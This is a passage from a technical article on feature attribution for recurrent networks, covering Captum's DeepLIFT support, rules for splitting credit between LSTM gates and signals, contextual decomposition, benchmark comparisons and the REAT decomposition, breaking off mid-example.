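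Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, originally calculated the multiplier $\Delta y / \Delta x$ with hooks, functions that run whenever data or gradients pass through a module. A forward hook stored the module's input and output, and a backward hook used them to calculate the multiplier, then deleted them. If a recurrent network called the same tanh module at three time steps, the values from step 3 overwrote those from the earlier steps. The backward pass started at step 3, where it used and deleted the stored values. No values were left for step 2, so Captum stopped with an error.

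Stopping is better than continuing with the wrong values. With a zero reference, the multiplier of tanh is about 0.48 for an input of 2 and about 0.92 for an input of 0.5. Using one step's values at another could roughly halve or double a contribution without a visible error.

Captum's *FAQ* advises against reusing modules with DeepLIFT. It also warns that attribution to a layer that runs several times generally covers only the last run. If a module computed $v\,x_t$ in the linear recurrence, attribution to the last run would cover 6 of the output's total of 9 and omit the contributions of the first two steps.

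An operation without a suitable rule can be more dangerous than a reused module, because it may not cause an error. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the genomics library tangermeme, shows this with a convolutional network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. To explain the predicted binding profile, the code uses a custom layer that multiplies each of 1,000 position scores by a probability calculated from all of them. Neither tangermeme nor the version of Captum in the tutorial had a rule for this layer, so both used ordinary gradients there. The sum of the contributions differed from the change in the output by 0.66 to 1.40, depending on the reference sequence. tangermeme printed a warning, but Captum did not.

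After the user registered the layer as nonlinear, the discrepancy fell below one millionth, and a weak binding pattern that had stood out in the faulty map disappeared. The check is easy and well worth making, since the tutorial attributes discrepancies that are regularly above 0.01 to missing rules and much smaller ones to rounding. But passing it does not prove that credit is divided correctly, because the registered rule makes the total correct by construction and treats each product as a function of its own score, although the probability depends on all 1,000 scores.

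Captum has since extended its implementation. As of a June 2026 copy of the source code, it intercepts individual tensor operations, including calls to tanh or the sigmoid that do not go through a module. Each call keeps its own actual and reference values, so a function that runs at 50 time steps has 50 separate records. The FAQ is out of date on this point and still describes such calls as unsuitable for DeepLIFT. The source code implies the following behaviour.

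| Part of the network | DeepLIFT in Captum, June 2026 source |
|---|---|
| Supported nonlinear module that runs once | Works through hooks |
| Same nonlinear module at several steps | Stops with an error |
| Same linear or convolutional module at several steps | Needs no special rule, since the gradient is already the correct multiplier |
| Supported nonlinear function at several steps | Has a separate multiplier for each call |
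| Product, quotient or matrix product of two changing quantities | Has its own rule |
| PyTorch's built-in LSTM, GRU or simple recurrent layer | Has no rules for the operations inside |

The library still implements only the Rescale rule, not RevealCancel. PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models, has a narrower implementation of DeepLIFT that uses multipliers for elementwise activations and ordinary gradients for everything else.

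PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers remain the main gap in Captum's support for DeepLIFT. PyTorch runs each of these layers as one operation, and according to Captum's *DeepLift* reference page, the library cannot reach the tanh and sigmoid functions inside. Captum's source code has no rule for the layer as a whole, so DeepLIFT uses the layer's ordinary gradient. The resulting scores look plausible but may not add up to the change in the output. Integrated gradients works with these layers, although on a graphics processor the user may first have to switch off cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast routines, because it does not compute gradients for recurrent layers outside training mode.

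For DeepLIFT, Captum advises users to write their own recurrent cell from separate operations. With the newer code, such a cell can use the same weight matrices at every step, call tanh and the sigmoid as functions, and have a rule for each product of a gate and a signal. Captum's product rule splits the change symmetrically between the two factors, which is one of several ways to divide it.

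## Gates: dividing credit when two signals are multiplied

LSTM cells multiply a gate by a signal, and both depend on the input. Unlike a sum, in which each term belongs to one input, this product has no natural division into contributions. For example, if the gate is $g = 0.8$ and the signal is $s = 0.5$, their product is $z = 0.4$, and setting either factor to zero removes the whole product.

Comparing the factors with reference values $g'$ and $s'$ shows where the ambiguity lies:

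$$gs - g's' = g'\,\Delta s + s'\,\Delta g + \Delta g\,\Delta s$$

The term $g'\Delta s$ comes from the signal alone and $s'\Delta g$ from the gate alone. The joint term $\Delta g\,\Delta s$ exists only because both factors changed. Conservation requires a method to assign the joint term but does not determine which factor should receive it. When both references are zero, the joint term is the entire 0.4. Samek and colleagues use the function $x \cdot y$ as an example of this problem, since near the origin $x$ and $y$ matter only jointly.

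Gradient×input counts the joint term twice. The derivative of $gs$ is $s$ with respect to the gate and $g$ with respect to the signal, so each factor receives a score of $gs = 0.4$, and the total is 0.8. If a signal passes through two gates in a row, the scores for the signal and both gates add up to three times the product.

In an LSTM the double counting is usually milder, because the gate's score passes back through a sigmoid. Without a bias, a gate of 0.8 has an input sum of about 1.39, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.16, so the gate's inputs receive $1.39 \cdot 0.16 \cdot 0.5 \approx 0.11$ instead of 0.4. At an input sum of 6, the gate is almost fully open and its inputs receive less than 0.01. Gradient×input is therefore least reliable for partly open gates.

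### Rules for dividing a product

LRP's epsilon rule covers only sums, so LRP needs a separate rule for products. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed the signal-take-all rule, which passes all the relevance to the signal. Ding and colleagues, working on machine translation, divided it in proportion to the values of the two factors. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, used the proportional rule and also equal halves. For a product with relevance 0.4, the rules give these results:

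| Rule | Gate's share | Gate, $g = 0.8$ | Signal, $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Equal halves | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Proportional | $\dfrac{g}{g+s}$ | 0.246 | 0.154 |
| Shapley, references $g' = 0.5$ and $s' = 0$ | $\dfrac{\Delta g\,(s+s')}{2\,\Delta z}$ | 0.075 | 0.325 |

The proportional rule is hard to justify, because the sum $g + s$ plays no part in the calculation it is supposed to explain. A fully open gate with a signal of 0.1 receives 91% of the credit. If the gate is 0.8 and the signal is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the product is −0.4 and the denominator shrinks to 0.3, so the gate gets −1.07 and the signal +0.67. A variant with absolute values prevents such oversized credits but still favours open gates.

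For the Shapley split, 0.5 is a reasonable reference for the gate because the sigmoid returns 0.5 when its input is zero. Raising the gate to 0.8 first changes nothing because the signal is still zero, and raising the signal to 0.5 then adds 0.4. In the other order, raising the signal adds 0.25 and raising the gate adds 0.15. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.075 to the gate and 0.325 to the signal. Integrated gradients, applied to the product along a straight path, gives the same numbers.

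Two of the other rules are special cases of this one. With a gate reference of 0 instead of 0.5, the Shapley split is 0.2 and 0.2, which matches the equal-halves rule. With a reference equal to the gate's actual value of 0.8, $\Delta g$ is zero, so the signal gets all the credit. The choice among these three rules therefore depends on which gate value counts as neutral.

### The case for giving gates nothing

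In an LSTM, a gate regulates how much information passes but is not meant to be information itself. Arras and colleagues (2017) add that the gate has already affected the relevance that reaches the product from above. Suppose a cell adds two signals of 0.5, one multiplied by a gate of 0.8 and the other by a gate of 0.1. The terms of the sum are 0.4 and 0.05, and signal-take-all gives each signal the full amount of its term. The identical signals therefore get scores that differ by a factor of eight, although neither gate receives any credit.

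Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give a more formal justification. They model the relevance of the product as

$$\hat{R}(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the input sums of the gate and the signal and $c$ is a constant. They then approximate this function by a first-order Taylor expansion around the nearest point where it equals zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the signal has to be zero at that point. The nearest such point is $(z_g, 0)$, where the gate has its actual value. The gate's term in the expansion vanishes there, which leaves everything to the signal.

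The expansion is exact if the cell uses the identity or a ReLU instead of tanh. With tanh, it overshoots. For a signal of 0.5, the input sum is 0.549, so the signal's term is $0.8 \cdot 0.549 = 0.44$ instead of 0.4. For a signal of 0.95, the term is 1.47 instead of 0.76. The derivation also assumes that the gate's neutral value is its current value. It shows that signal-take-all follows from a recognised framework, but not that a gate's inputs deserve no credit.

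The same rule works for gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM in which one gate $u_t$ mixes the old state with a candidate for the new one:

$$h_t = (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

With a gate of 0.8, an old state of 0.5 and a candidate of 0.25, the terms are 0.1 and 0.2. Signal-take-all passes 0.1 to the old state, 0.2 to the candidate and nothing to the gate. Opening the gate further would lower the state, but the scores do not reflect this. A score of zero for the gate would be right if the old state and the candidate were equal, because the gate's position would then make no difference.

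### Inputs that act only through a gate

The main objection to signal-take-all is that it ignores an input whose only role is to open or close a gate. Consider

$$F = \sigma(10x_B - 5)\,x_A, \qquad x_A = x_B = 1$$

The output is 0.993, and it falls to 0.007 if $x_B$ is zero. Signal-take-all assigns 0.993 to $x_A$ and nothing to $x_B$. Shapley values with zero references are 0.500 for $x_A$ and 0.493 for $x_B$. Someone who used the signal-take-all scores to choose which input to remove would remove $x_B$ and lose nearly the whole output.

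The problem is rarely this extreme in a trained LSTM, because every word feeds the signal as well as the gates. Negation is a good test, since a word like "not" mostly modifies other words. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) applied signal-take-all to a sentiment classifier and averaged the scores over 213 two-word phrases of the type "not good". As evidence for the negative class, the negation scored 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. So the rule does give negation credit in this model, although the scores cannot show how much additional effect the negation had through the gates.

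In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) applied signal-take-all to a two-layer language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs. The word "the" often scored about as high as the nouns or higher, which is puzzling because it has the same form in the singular and the plural. The scores of "the" and its noun had a correlation of −0.73, and their sum was about 0.29 times the noun's score plus a constant. This suggests that "the" scales down the noun's effect, which an additive score can represent only as an opposing contribution.

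The word "the" may be useful to the network. Hao found that capitalising the first word of each sentence improved accuracy on most sentence types, possibly because "The" helps mark the subject. Because the correct attribution is unknown, the experiment cannot show whether the network really relies on "the" or the rule assigned credit to the wrong word.

### LSTM cells redesigned for attribution

Instead of looking for a better rule, one can change the cell so that the choice of rule matters less. Arjona-Medina and colleagues took this approach in reinforcement learning, where *RUDDER* redistributes a delayed reward over the earlier steps of a sequence. The 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues, of which Arjona-Medina is joint first author, sets out the modified cell:

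$$z_t = a_z\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t)$$

The constants $a_z$ and $a_h$ set the scale. The current input enters only through the signal $z_t$. The gates depend only on the previous hidden state, so an input cannot open its own gate. The forget gate is fixed at 1, so stored values do not decay. The signal is always positive, so contributions of opposite sign cannot cancel in the memory and make the relevance calculation unstable. Because the memory can only grow, the cell uses negative biases, typically between −1 and −5 for the signal, to stop the memory from drifting upwards.

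This answers only part of the objection about gates. An early word can still change the hidden state, which can open the input gate for a later word. Under signal-take-all, the early word gets no credit for that effect.

The chapter also describes a cell without an output gate and one without any gates, in which $c_t = z_t + c_{t-1}$. The gateless cell's memory is a plain sum, so credit within it can be divided unambiguously. But the sum does not depend on the order of the inputs, so a single layer of gateless cells that passes on only its final state could not learn to subtract the second of two numbers from the first. The chapter argues that cells with different biases can specialise on different time steps, but in such a layer this would work only if the inputs carried information about time.

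When a redesigned cell uses sigmoids for both signal and gate, neither can reach zero, so the Taylor argument for signal-take-all no longer applies. The equal-halves and proportional rules may therefore work better in these cells than in standard ones.

### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP at a gate

Other researchers have extended DeepLIFT to the products in an LSTM in two ways. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (Poerner et al., 2018) combines the Rescale rule with signal-take-all, treating the gate as a weight, so the signal's multiplier is the gate's value. With a signal reference of zero, the signal in the running example gets $0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.4$, which is the whole change.

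If the signal's reference is not zero, treating the gate as a fixed weight violates conservation. With $g' = 0.5$ and $s' = 0.2$, the product rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a change of 0.3. A multiplier of 0.8 assigns the signal only $0.8 \cdot 0.3 = 0.24$. The missing 0.06 is $s'\Delta g$, the part of the change that comes from the gate alone. The signal's reference can easily be nonzero in an LSTM, because a reference sequence usually leaves a nonzero value in the cell state.

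DeepSHAP, an implementation in Lundberg and Lee's SHAP software, gives the gate a share of the credit. The README of the DeepLIFT code repository describes DeepSHAP's rule for products as based on Shapley values and preserving the total. For the running example, a Shapley rule gives 0.075 and 0.325. Captum's symmetric rule for products divides the change the same way.

Ancona and colleagues tested a version of DeepLIFT that violates conservation at products because their library, DeepExplain, uses ordinary gradients there. With references of 0.5 for the gate and 0 for the signal, the gradient assigns $0.3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.15$ to the gate and $0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 0.4$ to the signal. The total is 0.55, but the product changed by only 0.4. The excess is the joint term $\Delta g\,\Delta s$, which is counted in full for both factors. Arras and colleagues therefore regard the LRP results of Ancona and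 colleagues for recurrent networks as inconclusive.

The README recommends DeepSHAP over DeepExplain for LSTMs, which is sensible if conservation matters, but this does not settle whether gates should receive credit. Poerner and colleagues found LRP and their version of DeepLIFT the most consistent of the methods they tested, including on a subject-verb agreement task. As the README points out, they did not test DeepSHAP, and DeepLIFT's developers had not studied whether the signal-take-all approach was appropriate.

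### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition treats the interaction between gate and signal as a quantity in its own right. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed it to score whole phrases as well as words. The user chooses a word or phrase, and the method splits the hidden state and the cell state at every step into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

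The $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone. The $\gamma$ parts contain everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. All four parts start at zero.

At each step, the method first breaks the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate signal into pieces that come from the current word, from $\beta_{t-1}$, from $\gamma_{t-1}$ and from the bias. The sigmoid and tanh are nonlinear, so these pieces depend on the order in which one adds the terms. The method averages over the orders, much like a Shapley value. For tanh with two terms, the piece for $y_1$ is

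$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

The bias always comes first in the order, because Murdoch and colleagues found that this gave better results.

Next, the method multiplies out the product. Suppose that the gate of 0.8 consists of 0.5 from the bias, 0.1 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words, and that the signal of 0.5 consists of 0.3 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words. The product then has these parts:

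| Part of the product | Calculation | Value | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase's signal with the bias and the phrase's own gating | $(0.5 + 0.1) \cdot 0.3$ | 0.18 | $\beta$ |
| Phrase's signal with gating by other words | $0.2 \cdot 0.3$ | 0.06 | $\gamma$ |
| Other words' signal with gating by the phrase | $0.1 \cdot 0.2$ | 0.02 | $\gamma$ |
| Other words' signal with the bias and their own gating | $(0.5 + 0.2) \cdot 0.2$ | 0.14 | $\gamma$ |

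The method handles the product of the forget gate and the old cell state in the same way and adds the results to get the new cell state. It then splits the tanh of the cell state by the same averaging and multiplies both parts by the complete output gate. Decomposing the output gate as well did not improve the results. After the last word, multiplying $\beta_T$ by the output weights gives the phrase's score.

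The two parts always add up to the full state, so conservation holds for any one phrase, but it need not hold for a set of word scores. In the table above, the phrase scores 0.18. If the user selects the other words instead, they score 0.14. The remaining 0.08 is interaction between the phrase and the other words, and neither score includes it.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and on Yelp reviews. They compared each method's word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression that ignores word order. On the film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp, contextual decomposition reached 0.52, slightly below the 0.56 of an earlier decomposition method. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", only contextual decomposition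 marked "favorite" as positive. It also clearly separated positive negations such as "isn't a bad film" from negative ones such as "isn't very interesting".

These tests favour a method that removes context. Arras and colleagues object that a regression that doesn't use word order is a poor standard for an LSTM, which uses context. "Favorite" is positive by itself, but in "used to be my favorite" it may well have pushed the LSTM towards a negative prediction. Contextual decomposition and integrated gradients may both be right about that word, since they measure different things.

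### Addition and subtraction with one memory cell

In 2019, Arras and colleagues compared the methods on a task with a known answer. An LSTM read a sequence of two-component vectors, each with one non-zero entry. Two of the vectors had their number in the first component, and the network had to add these two numbers or subtract the later one from the earlier. The other vectors had irrelevant numbers in the second component.

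Each network had a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. The evaluation used 50 networks for each task, trained on sequences of 4 to 10 vectors and tested on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14, where their mean squared error was below 0.0001. The credit that a good attribution method gives the first number should therefore have a correlation of 1 with that number. For the second number, the correlation should be 1 in addition and −1 in subtraction. All other positions should get no credit. Occlusion, in the table below, sets one vector at a time to zero and measures the change in the output.

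| Method | Addition: first, second number | Share on the two numbers | Subtraction: first, second number | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25.4% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.95% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal halves | 0.29, 0.51 | 54.1% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42.3% |
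| LRP, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 18.1% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15.0% |
| LRP, absolute values | 0.07, 0.12 | 18.0% | 0.01, −0.23 | 15.1% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.9% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49.4% |

In subtraction, the proportional rule did no better than spreading relevance evenly over all positions, which would put about 15% on the two numbers. Splitting relevance equally between gate and signal also did poorly, especially for the earlier number, whose signal passes through more forget gates. Each gate halves the signal's relevance, so only about a thousandth remains after ten gates. Gradient×input passed both tasks despite its double counting, probably because the gates were close to fully open or closed.

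Occlusion and contextual decomposition passed the addition test but failed the subtraction test. A cell can add numbers without remembering their order, but to subtract them it has to treat a number differently depending on whether another came before it, which it does through its gates.

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the networks had always seen two relevant numbers during training and became unreliable when one was missing. This can explain only part of the failure, because about three quarters of the relevance went to irrelevant positions, and occluding one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. A better explanation is that the all-zero vector that occlusion inserts was unfamiliar at any position, since every training vector had a non-zero entry. In the addition task, this vector did no harm because zero adds nothing to the sum.

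The results also rule out the simpler explanation that the network treated a single remaining number as the first one. Removing $n_a$ from $n_a - n_b$ would then leave $+n_b$, and the occlusion score of the first number would be $n_a - 2n_b$. This score would have a correlation of about 0.45 with $n_a$, while the second number's score would have a correlation of −1 with $n_b$. The measured correlations, 0.99 and −0.69, show the opposite pattern.

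Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make the linear pieces in contextual decomposition inaccurate. But the pieces always add up to the gate's exact value, so any error must come from how the method divides the gate or groups the products. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) likewise identifies the allocation of credit between a phrase and its interactions as a separate source of error.

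This error can be large. Suppose a forget gate has a bias of zero and later inputs hold it open with an input sum of 4. The gate's value is then 0.98, of which 0.5 comes from the bias and 0.48 from the later inputs. A number stored in memory as 0.5 is still 0.46 after five steps. But contextual decomposition multiplies the part credited to that number by only 0.5 at each step and counts the rest as interaction, so the credited part drops to 0.016.

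An LSTM that only adds can use the bias to hold its forget gate open, and contextual decomposition credits the bias's effect to the number. This would explain why the method passes the addition test, but confirming it would require the trained networks' gate values.

The arithmetic test also has a gap, because it leaves out the kind of input that signal-take-all is most likely to miss. The original adding problem used markers to show which numbers mattered, and a marker would probably act mainly through the gates. Arras and colleagues removed the markers for the sound reason that nobody knows how much relevance a marker should get. They describe the test as a necessary but not sufficient requirement.

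### Deleting words from film reviews

The same evaluation also included a deletion test on real text. A bidirectional LSTM classified film reviews into five sentiment classes with an accuracy of 46.3%. Arras and colleagues then removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, choosing the words by their relevance to the true class. They removed the most relevant words first from sentences the model had classified correctly, which should lower accuracy, and the least relevant words first from sentences it had misclassified, which should raise accuracy.

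The results were scaled so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion by change in probability scores 100. Occlusion has an advantage because it is almost the same operation as the test.

| Method | Most relevant words removed first | Least relevant words removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
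| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient×input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute values | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal halves | −3 | 3 |

Signal-take-all came close to occlusion at finding the words that supported a prediction, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass. Occlusion and contextual decomposition need a separate pass for each word. All methods except probability-based occlusion were much weaker at finding words that counted against the true class.

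Contextual decomposition did well here although it had failed on subtraction, probably because sentiment classification is more like addition than subtraction. On the two-class version of the same dataset, Murdoch and colleagues reached 87.2% accuracy with an LSTM and 83.2% with a model that ignores word order. A method can therefore misjudge how words affect each other and still find most of the words that matter.

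Together, the two experiments are strong evidence against the proportional and equal-halves rules in standard LSTMs. They are weaker evidence for giving gates no credit, since neither experiment included a Shapley split with a gate reference of 0.5. The closest rule tested was equal halves, which corresponds to a gate reference of zero, a value a sigmoid never reaches.

### Gate rules in 2025 and 2026

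These comparisons are seven years old and involved small LSTMs, but the rule that performed best is still used. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies LRP to networks that model sequences of events, such as interactions between users of a social network. These networks keep a memory vector for each user and update it with a GRU or another recurrent cell. Liu and colleagues divide the relevance of the new memory between the old memory and the candidate in proportion to the two terms of the GRU equation. The gates receive no relevance, so this is in effect signal-take-all.

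The events' contributions add up to the network's output score, and Liu and colleagues use them to select a small set of events that should reproduce the prediction. On nine datasets, their selections reproduced it more accurately than those of four other methods. The advantage over the second-best method was statistically significant in about three quarters of the cases. Two of the four other methods were designed for networks without a memory, and the other two held the memory fixed. The comparison therefore supports tracing credit through the memory, but it does not test signal-take-all against another gate rule.

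Current software has no single standard rule for dividing the credit. For an LSTM built from separate operations, DeepLIFT with Captum's symmetric product rule gives different scores than LRP with signal-take-all, even when both conserve the total. The same choice arises in state-space models such as Mamba, which also multiply signals by input-dependent gates.

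## Contributions carried across many time steps

A gate rule determines how credit passes through a single product. In a long sequence, such a product occurs at every step, so even factors close to one multiply into large differences in credit between early and late inputs. An early input can end up with almost no credit, which may or may not be correct.

### The gradient as a product of Jacobians

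An input at step $t$ reaches the final output $F$ through the hidden states $h_t, h_{t+1}, \ldots, h_T$. The chain rule, applied to each link, gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_T}\;J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}$$

Each $J_k$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every component of one hidden state with respect to every component of the previous one. The gradient with respect to the last input contains none of these Jacobians, and the gradient with respect to an input 50 steps earlier contains 50.

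In the simple recurrent network, $J_k$ is the recurrent matrix $U$ with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh at that unit, which is $1 - h_k^2$. For a single unit with a recurrent weight of 0.9 and a state that stays at 0.5, the factor is $0.9 \cdot 0.75 = 0.675$. Over 50 steps, the product is about three billionths. With a factor of 1.1, it would be about 117. These are the vanishing and exploding gradients that make recurrent networks hard to train, and they affect gradient×input directly.

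An LSTM carries a hidden state and a cell state forward, so its complete Jacobian covers both. Most of the paths from one step to the next run through the hidden state and the weight matrices of the gates. One path to the new cell state avoids these and only multiplies the old cell state by the forget gate, so its derivative is $f_k$.

### The cell state as a sum of past updates

Substituting the cell-state equation into itself, step after step, turns the memory into a sum. With an initial cell state of zero:

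$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_t \odot z_t$$

Each step contributes its candidate $z_t$, scaled once by its own input gate and then by every later forget gate. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, point out that these weights can only shrink as the sequence goes on, which gives the LSTM a built-in preference for nearby words. The strength of the preference depends on how close the forget gates are to 1:

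| Forget gate at every step | Left after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | below $10^{-15}$ | below $10^{-30}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A sigmoid returns 0.9 for an input sum of about 2.2 and 0.99 for one of about 4.6. When the memory is multiplied by this output at every step, that modest difference in input changes what remains after 50 steps by a factor of more than 100. Each component of the memory has its own gates, so one component can retain information about an early word for the whole text while another loses it immediately.

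The terms always add up to the cell state, but a term would measure the effect of its input only if the gates and candidates stayed fixed when that input changed. Changing an input also changes the gates and candidates at later steps, because they depend on the previous hidden state and, through it, on all earlier inputs.

Suppose the first word of a three-word text adds only 0.1 to the memory but causes the input gate at step 3 to open to 0.9 instead of 0.1. The forget gates are 0.9, the second word adds nothing, and the candidate at step 3 is 0.8. The final memory is $0.081 + 0.72 = 0.801$, where the first word's term is 0.081. Removing that word would lower the memory to 0.08, a drop of 0.721. Most of this drop, 0.64, occurs because the first word changed how the network processed the third.

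Levy and colleagues tested how much LSTMs need this indirect influence by training variants with parts of the cell removed. They compared the variants' perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word, on a standard text collection. The full medium-sized LSTM had a perplexity of 83.9. Computing the candidate from the current word alone gave 80.5, a slight improvement. Computing the gates from the current word alone as well, so that an early word could no longer affect how the cell processed later ones, gave 83.3. Removing the gates altogether gave 140.9. In the larger configuration and in machine translation, removing the gates' access to the hidden state reduced quality somewhat, but far less than removing the gates.

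So a weighted sum of separately processed words can perform fairly well on language tasks. But the variants are different networks with their own weights, so a standard LSTM may still use the indirect route heavily even if another network could work without it.

### An additive decomposition for GRUs and LSTMs

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, turned the unrolled sum into an attribution method, which they named REAT. They start from a general update rule:

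$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the old state that survives step $t$, and $\tilde{h}_t$ is whatever the step adds. The score for a class, before its conversion to a probability, is $w_c \cdot h_T$, where $w_c$ is a row of output weights. The contribution of word $t$ is then

$$S_t = w_c \cdot \big(p_t \odot \tilde{h}_t\big), \qquad p_t = \alpha_{t+1} \odot \alpha_{t+2} \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_T$$

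The term $\tilde{h}_t$ is the evidence the word added, computed as the new state minus the retained part of the old state, and $p_t$ is the fraction of that evidence that remains at the end of the sequence. All the values in the formula come from a single forward pass.

A simpler method would credit each word with the change in the state, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, and ignore forgetting. For example, a one-unit state might go from 0 to 0.8, then to 0.5 and then to 0.45, retaining a fraction 0.5 of its previous value at the second step and 0.9 at the third. With an output weight of 1, the simpler method gives the three words 0.8, −0.3 and −0.05, while REAT gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0. The second word added 0.1 of positive evidence, but the simpler method gives it a negative score because the state lost half of the first word's contribution at the same step.

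Both sets of scores add up to 0.45, as they would for any choice of $\alpha$, because the subtracted part of each term cancels against the term before it. Conservation is therefore not evidence that the retained fractions are right. Because of the same cancellation, Du and colleagues' formula for phrases, which they present as an advantage over word-level methods, always equals the sum of the word scores. A phrase score for "not dislike" can still be sensible, because the evidence added at "dislike" already depends on the "not" before it, but the method assigns that interaction to the later word.

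A GRU follows the update rule exactly. The retained fraction is the part of the old state that the update gate lets through, which is $1 - u_t$ in the notation used above for the GRU. In an LSTM the cell state follows the rule, with $\alpha_t = f_t$, but the output depends on $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. Du and colleagues approximate the cell state as $h_t / o_t$, which treats tanh as if it returned its input unchanged, and obtain $\alpha_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$. Multiplied out over the sequence, the intermediate output gates cancel, and the contribution becomes

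$$S_t = w_c \cdot \Big[o_T \odot \big(\tanh(c_t) - f_t \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})\big) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big]$$

The approximation is good while the cell state is small, but REAT can give late words too little credit when the state is already large. If earlier words have raised a component to 2, and the last word adds 1 with the forget gate fully open, the earlier words together get 0.964 and the last word gets 0.031. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would divide the same total into 0.663 and 0.332.

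The bidirectional version handles two GRUs, one of which reads the text backwards, and adds the contributions from each. The backward GRU reads the first word last, so forgetting no longer disadvantages only early words.

Du and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classifiers. In 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but", they deleted the higher-scoring part and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger drop indicates a better attribution.

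| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Plain change in the state | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| Gradient×input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| LIME (a linear model fitted to the network's behaviour near the input) | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

The consistent advantage over the plain change in the state supports taking forgetting into account. The advantage over gradient×input is clear only for the LSTM, and the test includes only 142 texts. Even a method that simply favoured late words would often choose correctly in this test, because the part after "but" usually decides the sentiment.

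A second test used texts with both a positive and a negative adjective and checked whether the positive one scored higher for the positive class. It did in 84% to 93% of cases with REAT, depending on the network and dataset, and in 81% to 91% with gradient×input. This test measures agreement with human word lists, but a network may treat words differently. Du and colleagues obtained stronger evidence in the same study by changing a word in the input. An LSTM had rated a sentence with "terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT identified "terribly" as the main reason. When they replaced the word with "extremely", the prediction became positive.

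These experiments do not test long sequences, since Du and colleagues removed all Yelp reviews longer than 40 words. They also did not compare REAT with LRP, whose signal-take-all rule likewise gives the gates no credit.

### Forgotten inputs and flat derivatives

One reason an early input can get a small score is that the network has forgotten it. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, only about half a percent of an update remains after 50 steps. Unless the input also acted through the gates, a score near zero is then accurate, even if we expected the input to matter.

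In the other situation the input mattered, but the output no longer responds to small changes in it. A single recurrent unit with a strong connection to itself behaves this way:

$$h_t = \tanh(5h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

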